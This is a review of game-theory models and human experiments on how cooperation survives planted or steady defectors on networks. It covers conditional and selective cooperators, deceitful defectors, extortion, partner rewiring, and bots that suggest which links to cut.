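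The conditional cooperators differ in how cautious they are. Type j contributes to a group only if at least j of the other four members are willing to cooperate. Type 0 always contributes, and type 4 contributes only if the group has no defector. A willing member counts even if its own condition is not met and it contributes nothing. A stricter rule, under which a player counts only members no more cautious than itself, gave the same results.

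The multiplier that each type needs follows from the groups on either side of a small step in the front between cooperators and defectors. The cooperator at the step belongs to groups with one, two, three, four and five cooperators. The defector beside it belongs to groups with none, one, two, three and four. The difference in their income is what the full group pays each member, which is r. The cooperator pays 1 in every group to which it contributes, and for type j there are 5 − j of these. It therefore earns more than the defector if

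r > 5 − j

| Type | Willing partners required | Estimated minimum multiplier r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

The estimate is rough, because in the simulations unconditional cooperators survived above r = 3.748. But the ranking was right, and type 4 eliminated the defectors at any r above 1, even where contributions create barely any value.

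### How the defectors end up in quarantine

Players start in random positions and nearly every group contains a defector, so type 4 players contribute almost nothing. If half the players are type 4 and half are defectors, only one group in 32 has no defector. In such a group all five members contribute and each gains r − 1. Defectors never gain anything from type 4 players, because type 4 players don't contribute to a group that contains a defector. Members of the few active groups therefore earn slightly more than the players around them, and their neighbours copy them.

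As these clusters grow, a thin layer of inactive players forms around them. A type 4 player on a straight front has one defecting neighbour, which stops contributions in four of its five groups. It can still contribute to the group centred on the player behind it. At r = 1.05 the payoffs are as follows.

| Position | Groups receiving contributions | Payoff at r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Defector, anywhere | 0 | 0 |
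| Type 4 player on a straight front | 1 | 0.05 |
| Type 4 player beside a lone defector | 3 | 0.15 |
| Type 4 player one row behind the front | 4 | 0.20 |
| Type 4 player further back | 5 | 0.25 |

The player on the front earns its small profit from the cooperators behind it and gives the defectors nothing. At the noise level of the simulations (K = 0.5), a defector who compares itself with that player copies it 52.5 per cent of the time, while the player on the front copies the defector in 47.5 per cent of its own comparisons. The front therefore advances slowly into the defectors' territory.

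At a corner of that territory, a type 4 player beside a defector has two active groups instead of one, so the corners erode faster than the straight edges. The defectors end up in rounded, isolated bubbles, which shrink until they vanish. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to the way an immune system contains an infection.

When all six strategies started together at a low r, unconditional cooperators and types 1 to 3 died out quickly. They contributed alongside defectors, which let them displace some type 4 players for a while but also let the defectors profit from them. Once the defectors had wiped out these players, they lost that source of income, and type 4 then eliminated the defectors.

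At r = 4.5 every cooperative type survived until the defectors were gone. After that, everyone contributed, and only chance determined which type spread. One type eventually took over the lattice, and at high r each was about equally likely to do so. The same drift endangers TFT, although defectors could not return in these simulations because there was no mutation. If unconditional cooperators took over at a multiplier below 3.748, a later group of defectors could destroy cooperation. This risk is small at very low multipliers, where type 4 is almost certain to win.

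Szolnoki and Perc argue that quarantine is impossible in a well-mixed population because there is no front behind which cooperators can shelter. Type 4 players almost always meet a defector, so they survive only by behaving like defectors. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013) repeats this conclusion.

This depends on how the players mix, however. If groups of five form at random and half the population defects, a type 4 player finds four willing partners in one group out of 16 on average. It earns r − 1 in that group, while defectors among type 4 players never earn anything. Selection would therefore favour type 4 slightly, but at r = 1.05 its average advantage is only 0.003 per group. In larger groups, the advantage would be practically zero.

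Players in each group react only to that group's composition, so the shape of the network matters little as long as links last. Szolnoki and Perc expect the mechanism to work on other networks but warn that frequent rewiring could disable it.

Planted defectors would not decline in number, and they would reduce contributions by type 4 players more than they reduce cooperation under TFT. If a share f of the players, chosen at random, always defect, type 4 players contribute in (1 − f)⁵ of the groups, which is 59 per cent with 10 per cent defectors and 17 per cent with 30 per cent defectors. TFT players who answer each neighbour separately would keep cooperating on 81 and 49 per cent of the links, respectively.

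### Defectors who pay to pass as cooperators

The quarantine works only if cooperators can recognise defectors. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, weakened that assumption in a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. Conditional cooperators recognise an open defector with probability p and then refuse to cooperate with it. Deceitful defectors pay a cost γ in every interaction and always pass as cooperators. In the milder of the two games simulated, the payoffs per neighbour were:

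| | Conditional cooperator | Open defector | Deceitful defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional cooperator** | 1 | 0 if recognised, −0.3 if not | −0.3 |
| **Open defector** | 0 if recognised, 1.3 if not | 0 | 0 |
| **Deceitful defector** | 1.3 − γ | −γ | −γ |

Conditional cooperators, open defectors and deceitful defectors form another cycle. Conditional cooperators displace open defectors if they recognise them often enough. Open defectors displace deceitful ones, because disguise lowers a defector's payoff against other defectors. Deceitful defectors in turn displace conditional cooperators.

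In a well-mixed population, a deceitful defector earns more than a cooperator against cooperators only if γ is below 0.3. On the lattice, deceitful defectors could survive at somewhat higher costs, and cooperators were certain to take over completely only if γ was above 0.401 and p above 0.266. Deceitful defectors can survive at these higher costs because neighbours compare payoffs directly. At γ = 0.31, a lone deceitful defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 0.99 = 3.96, slightly less than the 4 that a cooperator earns in a cooperative area. But its neighbours earn only 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, so they copy it.

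Raising the cost of deceit, γ, did not always reduce deceit. When open defectors were always recognized (p = 1), deceitful defectors became more common as γ rose, until the open defectors died out. Further increases in γ then made deceitful defectors less common. Open defectors survive by displacing deceitful ones, so a cost that weakens deceitful defectors harms open defectors most. The same principle explains why TFT benefits from a greater temptation to defect.

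Better recognition did not always help cooperators. At γ = 0.2, raising p eventually reduced the number of open defectors, but deceitful ones replaced them and the share of cooperators hardly changed. In the harsher game, where an exploiter earns 1.7 and its victim loses 0.7, cooperators took over the whole lattice at some intermediate values of p but coexisted with both kinds of defector at higher values.

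These results assume that nobody can see through the disguise. Szolnoki and Perc note that if cooperators sometimes could, the cost of deceit would only be a disadvantage. Still, the model shows that cooperators can defeat the defectors they recognise without securing cooperation.

### Investing in the most successful neighbour

A rule that ignores strategies avoids the problem of recognising them. In *Blocking defector invasion by focusing on the most successful partner* (2020), Szolnoki and Chen returned to the public goods game with groups of five. An ordinary cooperator contributes 1 to each of its five groups. A selective cooperator contributes 1 to its own group and the remaining 4 to the group of whichever neighbour earned the most, even if that neighbour defects.

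At r = 3, where ordinary cooperators die out, selective cooperators took over the lattice. Even when cooperators were selective only half the time, everyone eventually cooperated at r ≈ 3.7, where ordinary cooperators lose to defectors. Szolnoki and Chen found similar results on a random regular graph with four neighbours per player.

At r = 3, each unit contributed gives every group member 0.6. When the defector at the step in the front faces ordinary cooperators, it receives a share of ten contributions and earns 6, while the cooperator beside it earns 4 after subtracting its own contributions. Selective cooperators near the front usually invest in someone behind the front, because players there earn more. The defector then receives only 1.2, from what its two cooperating neighbours put into their own groups.

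The selective cooperator at the step also gets little from the groups along the front, but it receives a share from the group behind. If that group's central player attracts one other supporter besides the cooperator at the step, the group collects 9 units and gives each member 5.4. The cooperator at the step then earns 1.6 after costs, more than the defector's 1.2. With no other supporter it loses 0.8, so the front holds only where support is concentrated.

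Selective cooperation also avoids the indirect danger that TFT faces. When Szolnoki and Chen let ordinary cooperators, selective cooperators and defectors compete, the ordinary cooperators always died out, so they could not accumulate among selective cooperators and let defectors invade. Both other types invaded the ordinary cooperators' territory, and defectors took most of it before selective cooperators displaced them.

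The weakness of selective cooperators is that they would invest in a successful defector. This almost never happened on the lattice, because defectors near selective cooperators earned little. On a network with hubs, Szolnoki and Chen expect a defecting hub to lose its income once its neighbours copy it, as in the simulations of Iwagami and Masuda. If the hub were a planted defector and its neighbours did not copy it, it could keep collecting their contributions.

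### Players who extort

Some strategies exploit conditional cooperators without defecting all the time. An extortionate player cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but keeps a larger share of the gains. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (2014), Szolnoki and Perc let extortioners compete with unconditional cooperators, defectors, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS).

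When players on a square lattice imitated their neighbours, extortioners and unconditional cooperators always died out. Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) took over in mild dilemmas. In stronger ones, WSLS, tit-for-tat (TFT) and defectors survived in a cycle in which WSLS displaced TFT, TFT displaced defectors and defectors displaced WSLS.

The result changed when players considered a randomly chosen strategy and tended to adopt it if it would earn more against their current neighbours. Strategies could then reappear after dying out. In strong dilemmas, defectors emerged among the WSLS players. Extortioners then spread among the defectors by chance, because an extortioner surrounded by defectors earns the same as a defector would. Unconditional cooperators could then return, because cooperating with an extortioner, unlike cooperating with a defector, brings a positive payoff. All five strategies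 coexisted on the square lattice and the random regular graph in strong dilemmas, and on a scale-free graph at every strength of the dilemma.

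## People playing on networks with computer-run defectors

The models above give every player a rule and work out how defectors affect it. Experimenters can instead let people play however they like and have a computer defect in some positions. Suri and Watts (2011) came closest to this design in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

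### Twenty-four positions, five neighbours each

Each network had 24 players with five neighbours each, and each game lasted ten rounds. Every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. A contributed point paid 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost 0.6 points and the neighbours gained 2 in total. In donation-game terms, b/c was 3.3. Each player earned 24 points per round if everyone contributed everything and 10 if nobody contributed. Players saw what each neighbour had given in the last round, but they had to make a single contribution that benefited all five.

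The five networks ranged from separate groups to a random regular graph. In the table below, clustering is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are neighbours of each other.

| Network | Clustering | Average distance between connected players | Games with people only | Games with four computer-run non-contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate groups of six | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 |
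| Two separate groups of twelve | 0.80 | 1.81 | 3 | 2 |
| Ring of four loosened groups | 0.60 | 2.54 | 8 | 9 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 | 2 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 2.01 | 4 | 2 |

There were 113 games. Forty of them, in groups of four, served to check that pay levels made little difference and that online players behaved like those in a physical laboratory. In 23 games, people filled all 24 positions on a network. In 30 more, a computer played four positions and contributed either all 10 points or nothing in every round. In the last 20, the computer's positions were all full contributors, placed in two adjacent pairs.

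When people filled every position, contributions declined similarly over the ten rounds on all five networks. Suri and Watts compared the networks round by round and found no significant difference; the smallest p-value was 0.17. With only three to eight games per network, the test could have missed a moderate effect, especially because games that happened to start with high contributions tended to stay high.

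The theory of network reciprocity gives little reason to expect a difference here. The degree rule does not favour plain cooperators at b/c = 3.3 with five neighbours. People also could not copy their most successful neighbours, because they saw neighbours' contributions but not their earnings. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of models and experiments, lists low benefit-to-cost ratios among the possible reasons network structure alone has not sustained cooperation among people.

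### Next to someone who never contributes

In the 30 games with spread-out computer players, each person had exactly one of them as a neighbour, except on the random regular graph, where two people had two and two people had none. Nobody told the participants that a computer might be playing.

The full contributors raised the average contribution of the other 20 players on every network, and the non-contributors lowered it. People were as likely to give less next to a non-contributor as to give more next to a full contributor, so Suri and Watts call them conditional cooperators.

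Conditional cooperation is no more effective in tightly knit groups, though, because people match low contributions as well as high ones. Two neighbours of the same computer player gave more similar amounts if they were also linked to each other, but they gave no more on average. The computer players had about the same effect in the separate groups of six as on the random regular graph, which had less than a tenth as many triangles.

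People gave less beside a non-contributor even though they could still gain from cooperation. If everyone but one neighbour contributed fully, a person beside that neighbour earned 20 points per round and the neighbour would have earned 30. If nobody contributed, the person earned 10. Under the accumulated-payoff rule, one defecting neighbour out of five raises the b/c needed for full cooperation only from 1 to 1.25, far below the 3.3 in this game. People apparently reacted to what their neighbours did and not just to whether they were making a loss.

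### How far the effect travels

When full contributors were placed in adjacent pairs, some people had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps from the nearest one. People beside two full contributors gave more than people beside none, but less than people beside one. Suri and Watts take this as a sign that reliable givers encourage free riding. People two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without computer players, so the positive effect reached only direct neighbours.

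A weak response to each neighbour would be enough to explain this. When the full contributors were spread out, the 20 people together gave between 0.80 and 1.38 points more for each extra point the full contributors gave, depending on the network. If people changed their contribution by an eighth of any change in a neighbour's contribution one round earlier, they would together give about one point more for each extra point over ten rounds, which is within the observed range. But the effect would be eight times weaker one link further on. If a computer player gave 5 points more than a person would have, someone who shares one neighbour with it would give only about 0.08 points more, which is too small a difference to detect with four to six games per network.

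If people respond this weakly to non-contributors too, the harm from a planted defector would fade quickly with distance, whereas it sweeps through the network when tit-for-tat players must make the same move towards all their neighbours and react to a single defector among them. The harm would also depend on how many people are connected to the defectors. Two defectors with five neighbours each can directly affect ten people if they are apart, but at most eight if they are adjacent.

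Suri and Watts's games show how people respond to a defector next to them, but not whether defection spreads further. The adjacent pairs of computer-run players were always full contributors. In the games with non-contributors, almost everyone was next to one, so there was almost no one further away on whom to measure a weaker effect.

Evidence from games in which people can only cooperate or defect is less reassuring. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011), groups of about 20 people played such a game. A cooperator paid 50 points per neighbour and each neighbour received 100, so b/c was 2. On the networks that stayed fixed, a cooperator whose neighbours all defected had about ten times the odds of switching to defection of one whose neighbours all cooperated. A defector whose neighbours all cooperated had only 2.2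 times the odds of switching to cooperation of one whose neighbours all defected. Both figures follow from the regressions in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, a reanalysis by Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013).

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) found a similar imbalance in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 sessions of a game with the same payoffs and fitted curves to how people changed their moves. For a person with five neighbours, the curves give these chances:

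| Neighbours who defected, out of five | Chance that a cooperator defects next | Chance that a defector cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59% |
| 1 | 13% | 46% |
| 2 | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4 | 74% | 16% |
| 5 | 89% | 10% |

A person's next move depends as much on their own last move as on their neighbours' moves, a pattern known as moody conditional cooperation. A cooperator with three defecting neighbours is more likely than not to stop cooperating, whereas a defector is more likely than not to start cooperating only if all five neighbours cooperate.

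These chances can be used to estimate roughly what would happen if one defector were planted beside every person, as in Suri and Watts's arrangement. If 65 per cent of people cooperate at first and everyone responds in the average way, about 46 per cent still cooperate in round 6 without planted defectors, but only about 16 per cent with them. The estimate probably exaggerates the decline, because in one set of groups that had a few chances to change neighbours and no computer players, 36 per cent of people were still cooperating after 30 rounds. But it suggests that a single defector per person can greatly reduce cooperation when people must choose between full cooperation and none.

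### What the games could not test

Participants in Suri and Watts's games made one contribution for all five neighbours, so the games did not test tit-for-tat applied to each neighbour separately, the rule that contains planted defectors best in the models. Topology made no difference in the games, but this result covers only different arrangements of a fixed number of links. Because the networks had no hubs, it does not show whether scale-free graphs protect cooperation better or worse than others. On the three connected networks, no two players were more than five links apart, which left little room for cooperation to survive in a region far from the defectors.

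The games lasted only ten rounds, whereas the models describe long-run states, and the participants knew when the game would end. Each network except the ring had only two games with non-contributors. All the players came from the same panel of 152 people, some of whom played dozens of times, though Suri and Watts found no difference between how much experienced players and others gave.

### Carrying defection over to the next partner

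People might pass defection on even when they are not forced into a single move. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 4,171 Americans. Each participant first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner, which always cooperated, always defected, moved at random or played tit-for-tat. Half were told truthfully that the partner was a bot, and the others believed it was a person. Everyone then played ten rounds with another participant.

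People who had faced a constant defector began the second game cooperating about as often as those who had faced a random partner, but they cooperated less from round 3 in the first experiment and round 4 in the second. The odds ratios for this widening gap were 0.66 and 0.88, where 1 would mean that both groups changed at the same pace. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people from the same treatment, so exploited people played each other. In the second, they paired people regardless of treatment, so the smaller effect there is the better guide to a network in which few people know a defector.

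Both estimates compare people who had cooperated equally often in the first game. They may therefore understate the total carry-over, because some of it could come from a habit of defecting that people picked up while facing the defector.

A tit-for-tat partner, by contrast, made people more likely to cooperate at the start of the second game. The odds of cooperating were 3.1 times as high as with a random partner in the first experiment and 1.9 times as high in the second. In the second experiment, this benefit was gone by about round 5. The harm from a constant defector took longer to appear but lasted for the rest of the game.

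These effects resemble crosstalk, in which a player acts on its memory of somebody else, although here people met their partners one after another. The new partner had done nothing wrong, and people could easily have treated them separately from the previous one. Letting people respond to each partner separately may therefore not contain defection as completely as it does in the model without crosstalk.

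Knowing that their first partner was a bot in itself made people less likely to cooperate with the next person. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times what they were after an apparently human partner in the first experiment, and 0.74 times in the second. Someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time would therefore do so 32 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. Yet by round 7 of the first experiment, people cooperated more with a constant defector they knew was a bot than with an apparent person who always defected, perhaps because they were trying to coax the bot into cooperating or because they resented it less. Suri and Watts's participants had no reason to think that a non-contributor was a machine, so they may have reacted more strongly than people who knew they were playing with one.

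### Letting people choose their neighbours

On a fixed network, people can respond to a defecting neighbour only by changing how they play. Rand and colleagues also ran sessions in which people could change whom they played with. After each round, the software picked a share of all pairs at random and told one member of each pair what the other had just done. That person could then cut the link between them or, if there was none, create one.

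Cooperation declined when the network stayed fixed, when it changed at random and when the software picked 10 per cent of pairs per round. It stayed high when the software picked 30 per cent. In a group of 20, each person makes about one decision about a link per round at the 10 per cent rate and about three at the 30 per cent rate. People mostly cut links to defectors and formed links with cooperators, so cooperating brought a person better neighbours.

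Jordan and colleagues found in their reanalysis that defection still spread from neighbour to neighbour in these changing networks, but cooperation at first did not. In the early rounds, when links changed frequently, defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, presumably to attract new partners. From round 5, when few new links were forming, defectors with more cooperating neighbours became more likely to switch.

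Shirado and colleagues tested nine rates between 0 and 100 per cent. Cooperation held up best at 70 per cent and declined at 30 per cent, the rate that had sustained it in Rand and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differed in length. Shirado and colleagues' game lasted 15 rounds, while Rand and colleagues' had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round and so lasted five rounds on average. At low rates, cooperators became linked to more and more defectors. At the highest rates, defectors formed new links with cooperators faster than cooperators could cut them, because a new link did not need the other person's consent.

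People need far fewer opportunities to change links if they can choose which ones to change. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) had groups of 24 play 12 rounds and let them see everybody's recent moves. Anyone could cut a link alone, but a new link needed both sides' agreement. Allowing a single change every three rounds significantly increased cooperation, and more frequent changes increased it further, but by less and less. When people could make changes every round or every third round, between 80 and 100 per cent cooperated until cooperation collapsed near the end of the game. Unlike Shirado and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found no rate that was too high, and the consent rule is a likely reason.

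In the experiment in *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011), people played a separate repeated game with each partner. They too cooperated more if they could break links, and they mostly broke links with defectors. Partner choice therefore helps cooperation even when people can already respond to each neighbour separately.

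### Punishing defectors or only avoiding them

Cutting a link to a defector can punish the defector, who loses the income from that link and may start cooperating, or it can just protect the person who cuts it. Wang and colleagues found that with ordinary payoffs, cooperators rarely cut links to defectors for either reason, and they accepted about 40 per cent of the links that defectors proposed when changes were possible every round. Cooperators and defectors separated mostly because cooperators did not seek out defectors, and defectors proposed links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators.

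The payoffs explain this. A cooperator gained 4 points per round from a new link to another cooperator but saved only 1 by cutting a link to a defector, so a player with one change to make did better by adding a link. Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that cooperators lost more points from each link to a defector.

| Points per round from one link | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
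|---|---|---|
| Cooperator linked to a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator linked to a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector linked to a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Defector linked to a defector | 1 | −1 |
| **Share of changes that cut a link** | 10% | 22% |

With the modified payoffs, players saved more by cutting a link to a defector than they would gain from linking to a new cooperator, and defectors lost money on links with each other. Cooperation was higher and lasted longer. In seven of nine games, more than 90 per cent of people cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds.

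But opportunity cost cannot be the whole explanation. In some games with the original payoffs, almost all players were linked to each other by round 4, so there were hardly any links left to add and cutting a link had no opportunity cost. When a few people defected in later rounds, cooperators still started defecting instead of cutting their links to the defectors, and defection spread through the group.

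Defectors differ in how they respond to losing links. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), people who had refused to cooperate in Rand and colleagues' experiment were twice as eager to cooperate after being excluded. But Shirado and colleagues also found people who defected from the start and seemed unaffected by losing links. When cooperators had no more chances to cut links to these people, defection spread from them to the conditional cooperators around them.

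A planted defector is the extreme case of this type, so cutting links can only limit its reach. None of these rewiring experiments included one, but their rules determine how well people could avoid it. Under the rules of Rand and colleagues and Shirado and colleagues, each side is equally likely to get the next decision about a given pair. If the defector creates a link whenever it can and everybody else cuts links to it whenever they can, in the long run it is linked to half of the other players, or about eight people in a group of 17. A higher rewiring rate only gets it there sooner. Under the consent rule of Wang and colleagues, people could cut every link to the defector and refuse new ones, if they were willing to.

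### Bots that suggest whom to leave

People who do not cut links on their own may do so if somebody offers them the chance. Shirado and Christakis (2020) used computer players to offer that chance in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. Groups of 16 people played for 30 rounds at b/c = 2, and in each round the software offered about six pairs a chance to change their link. In most conditions, every person also had one computer player as a neighbour.

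Cooperation still declined when bots only cooperated or played tit-for-tat with their human neighbour. Changing the links helped. In three conditions, the bots always cooperated and also gave their neighbours extra chances to make or break links with other people, which raised the share of pairs whose link could change each round from 5 to 16 per cent.

| Bots' behaviour | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
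|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Offer changes at random | 67% | 68% |
| Offer new links to cooperators | 70% | 32% |
| Offer to cut links to defectors | 60% | 79% |

Extra chances to link to cooperators harmed cooperation because defectors got them too. Only offers to cut links to defectors raised cooperation above its starting level. These offers also helped cooperators to cluster, and the cooperators in these groups gradually began to earn more than the defectors. The defectors in these groups were people, and some of them started cooperating. The rise in cooperation to 79 per cent includes these people, so it would probably be smaller if the defectors were computer-run players that always defected.

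Telling people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots did not weaken the effect. A single bot with five links also raised cooperation in a group of 16 when it followed a more flexible strategy. The bot dropped its links to defectors and sought out cooperators. It offered these cooperators the chance to leave any defecting neighbours, and introduced them to other cooperators only once they had no defecting neighbours left. By the later rounds, more than half of its actions were introductions, which had destroyed cooperation when bots offered them to everybody from the start.

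## People playing on lattices where some players always defect

Suri and Watts placed computer players that defected at chosen positions in the network. Several larger experiments had no planted defectors, but some participants chose to defect in every round or nearly every round. Most of the others kept adjusting to what their neighbours did, so the games show how people respond when steady defectors are all around them.

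### Steady defectors among 169 students

In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), Grujić, Fosco and colleagues placed 169 students on a 13-by-13 lattice that wrapped around at its edges. Each student had eight neighbours and played the same move against all of them. The payoffs per neighbour, in cents, were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0.

The same students played three stages. They had fixed neighbours for 47 rounds, then moved to random positions before each of 60 rounds, and then had fixed neighbours again for 58 rounds. In the first stage, cooperation began above 50 per cent and settled near 20 per cent after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20 per cent in the second stage. In the third, it rose to 32 per cent but soon fell back to about the same level.

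| Type of player | Fixed neighbours, opening stage | Reshuffled neighbours | Fixed neighbours, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reacted to neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

In the final stage, 41 per cent of the students were steady defectors, meaning that they defected more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours had done. Another 5 per cent were steady cooperators by the same standard. If the steady defectors had been scattered at random, only about 1.5 per cent of players would have had none among their eight neighbours, so cooperators had almost nowhere to cluster away from them.

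The 91 students who reacted to their neighbours were moody conditional cooperators, meaning that their next move depended on their own last move as well as on their neighbours' moves. Based on straight lines fitted to the final stage, their chance of cooperating after they had defected was 21 per cent, whatever their neighbours had done. After they had cooperated, it rose from 34 per cent if no neighbour had cooperated to 98 per cent if all had.

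When players' positions changed every round, their reaction to cooperative neighbours reversed. Grujić and colleagues take this as a sign that moody cooperation is a form of reciprocity, which is pointless towards people one will not meet again.

Unlike the players in Nowak and May's model, which the experiment imitated, the students did not copy their most successful neighbours. More than 70 per cent of moves were compatible with such copying, but the share was about the same when the researchers shuffled the players' positions in the data. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the most successful neighbour.

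### How a moody player fares beside steady defectors

The fitted rates make it possible to work out how much harm steady defectors do. Suppose a share x of a moody player's neighbours cooperates in each round. The player's long-run rate of cooperation r satisfies

r = r × (0.34 + 0.64x) + (1 − r) × 0.21

because it either cooperated last time or did not. This gives r = 0.21/(0.87 − 0.64x), which is 24 per cent if all neighbours always defect. Now let a share of the population always defect and everyone else be moody. On a network where players have many neighbours, x is close to the cooperation rate of the whole population.

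| Players who always defect | Cooperation among moody players | Cooperation in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 31% |
| 20% | 29% | 23% |
| 40% | 27% | 16% |
| 80% | 25% | 5% |

Players who always defect hardly change how the others behave. They lower overall cooperation mainly by not cooperating themselves. Moody players' cooperation cannot be pushed below 24 per cent, because they return to cooperation in about one in five rounds after defecting, even if nobody has encouraged them. This also means they cannot protect themselves. In a donation game, a moody player surrounded by defectors would lose c in about a quarter of the rounds, half as often as under win-stay, lose-shift but far more often than under tit-for-tat.

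The defectors also have little cooperation to destroy. Even without them, cooperation under the rule stays at about a third, because moody players face other moody players who often defect.

### Whether the mixture can last

The three kinds of player earned similar amounts, which suggests nobody had a reason to change type. Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, asked whether such a mixture could be stable over the long periods in which human strategies may have evolved. They applied the replicator equation to a population whose members meet in random groups.

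In this analysis, mostly cooperators cooperate with probability p and mostly defectors with probability 1 − p. Moody players cooperate with probability q after defecting. After cooperating, they cooperate again with a probability that rises from p₀ if nobody else cooperated to p₁ if everybody did. Each round leaves the group in one of a few states, which for two players are that both cooperated, only one did, or neither did. The chance of each next state depends only on the present one, so the game is a Markov chain. Over many rounds, each state takes up a fixed share of the time, and weighting the payoffs by these shares gives each type's average earnings.

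For p = 0.83, q = 0.20, p₀ = 0.40 and p₁ = 0.80, two moody players both cooperate in 14 per cent of rounds, only one cooperates in 36 per cent, and neither does in 50 per cent. With the experiment's payoffs of 10, 7 and 0, each earns 2.77 per round on average. The same method gives the other entries.

| Row player's average payoff | Against mostly cooperator | Against mostly defector | Against moody player |
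|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly cooperator** | 6.23 | 1.28 | 3.21 |
| **Mostly defector** | 7.88 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| **Moody player** | 7.24 | 1.56 | 2.77 |

Mostly cooperators earn more than the other types against moody players, who cooperate with them 43 per cent of the time but with mostly defectors only 27 per cent. Mostly defectors earn the most against both mostly cooperators and other mostly defectors. All three types earn 2.79 when the population is about 11 per cent mostly cooperators, 39 per cent mostly defectors and 50 per cent moody players, and the population returns to this mixture after a small disturbance. In the final stage of the experiment, the shares were 5, 41 and 54 per cent.

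Universal defection is stable too. If there are no cooperators, moody players must make up at least 23 per cent of the population to gain on the defectors. The "defectors" here still cooperate in 17 per cent of rounds. If cooperators always cooperated and defectors always defected (p = 1), and the other rates stayed the same, no mixture would give all three types equal payoffs.

The resemblance to the experiment is also less impressive because the example's rates are only close to those people showed. With rates fitted to the experiment, the three types never coexist, even when players interact in pairs. In that case, defectors take over with the opening stage's rates, and moody players take over from almost any starting mixture with the final stage's rates.

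Larger groups make coexistence harder. For groups of three, Grujić and colleagues found suitable rates not far from those of the experiment. For groups of four, the steady types had to be almost perfectly steady, and changing one rate by about 1 per cent visibly shifted the mixture. They found no mixture for groups of five and proved that none exists in very large groups.

The proof relies on one player's move hardly affecting what the others do in a very large group. Everyone then faces the same share κ of cooperative moves, so whoever cooperates less earns more. With the experiment's payoffs, a player who mostly defects earns (2p − 1) × 3κ more per partner than one who mostly cooperates, whatever the mixture. In a small group, cooperating brings some compensation because moody partners respond to the cooperator's own moves, but this disappears in a very large one.

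Grujić and colleagues point out that moody players can take over even from defectors in very large groups, for certain rates of cooperation. This does little for cooperation, because by the same reasoning moody players displace players who mostly defect only if they cooperate even less often than those players do.

The experiment used groups of nine, a player and eight neighbours. According to the theory, the mixture that appeared should not occur in groups of that size. One possible reason is that human strategies did not spread by payoff in the way the replicator equation assumes. Another is that people treat their neighbours as one average opponent and carry over habits that work in pairs. The 91 moody students may also have followed many different rules that look like a single rule only when averaged.

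It is also doubtful whether the mixture was ever in equilibrium. If neighbours cooperate in a share κ of rounds, a player who cooperates in a share r of rounds earns κ × (10 − 3r) per neighbour. Someone who cooperates 27 per cent of the time earns only about 8 per cent less than someone who never does, so the payoffs almost guarantee similar earnings. A later comparison of such experiments found that people who cooperate more earn less, according to *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017).

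### The same result on two very different networks

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the game with 1,229 students from 42 secondary schools. They put 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. In simulations where players imitate each other, uneven networks like this usually support far more cooperation than lattices.

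The two groups of students behaved almost identically. Cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent on both networks. People with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than people with few, though the network had too few hubs for a precise comparison. Players could see their neighbours' earnings on the screen, but these did not predict what anyone did next.

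The slow part of the decline may come from people who gave up cooperating for good. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that the number of people with a low cooperation rate grew throughout the game. The earlier lattice experiment could still fit this explanation, even though the moody rule hardly changed between its first 20 and last 20 rounds. People who have given up no longer make any moves straight after cooperating, so their change would show only in the cooperation rate after defections, which did fall in the opening stage of that experiment.

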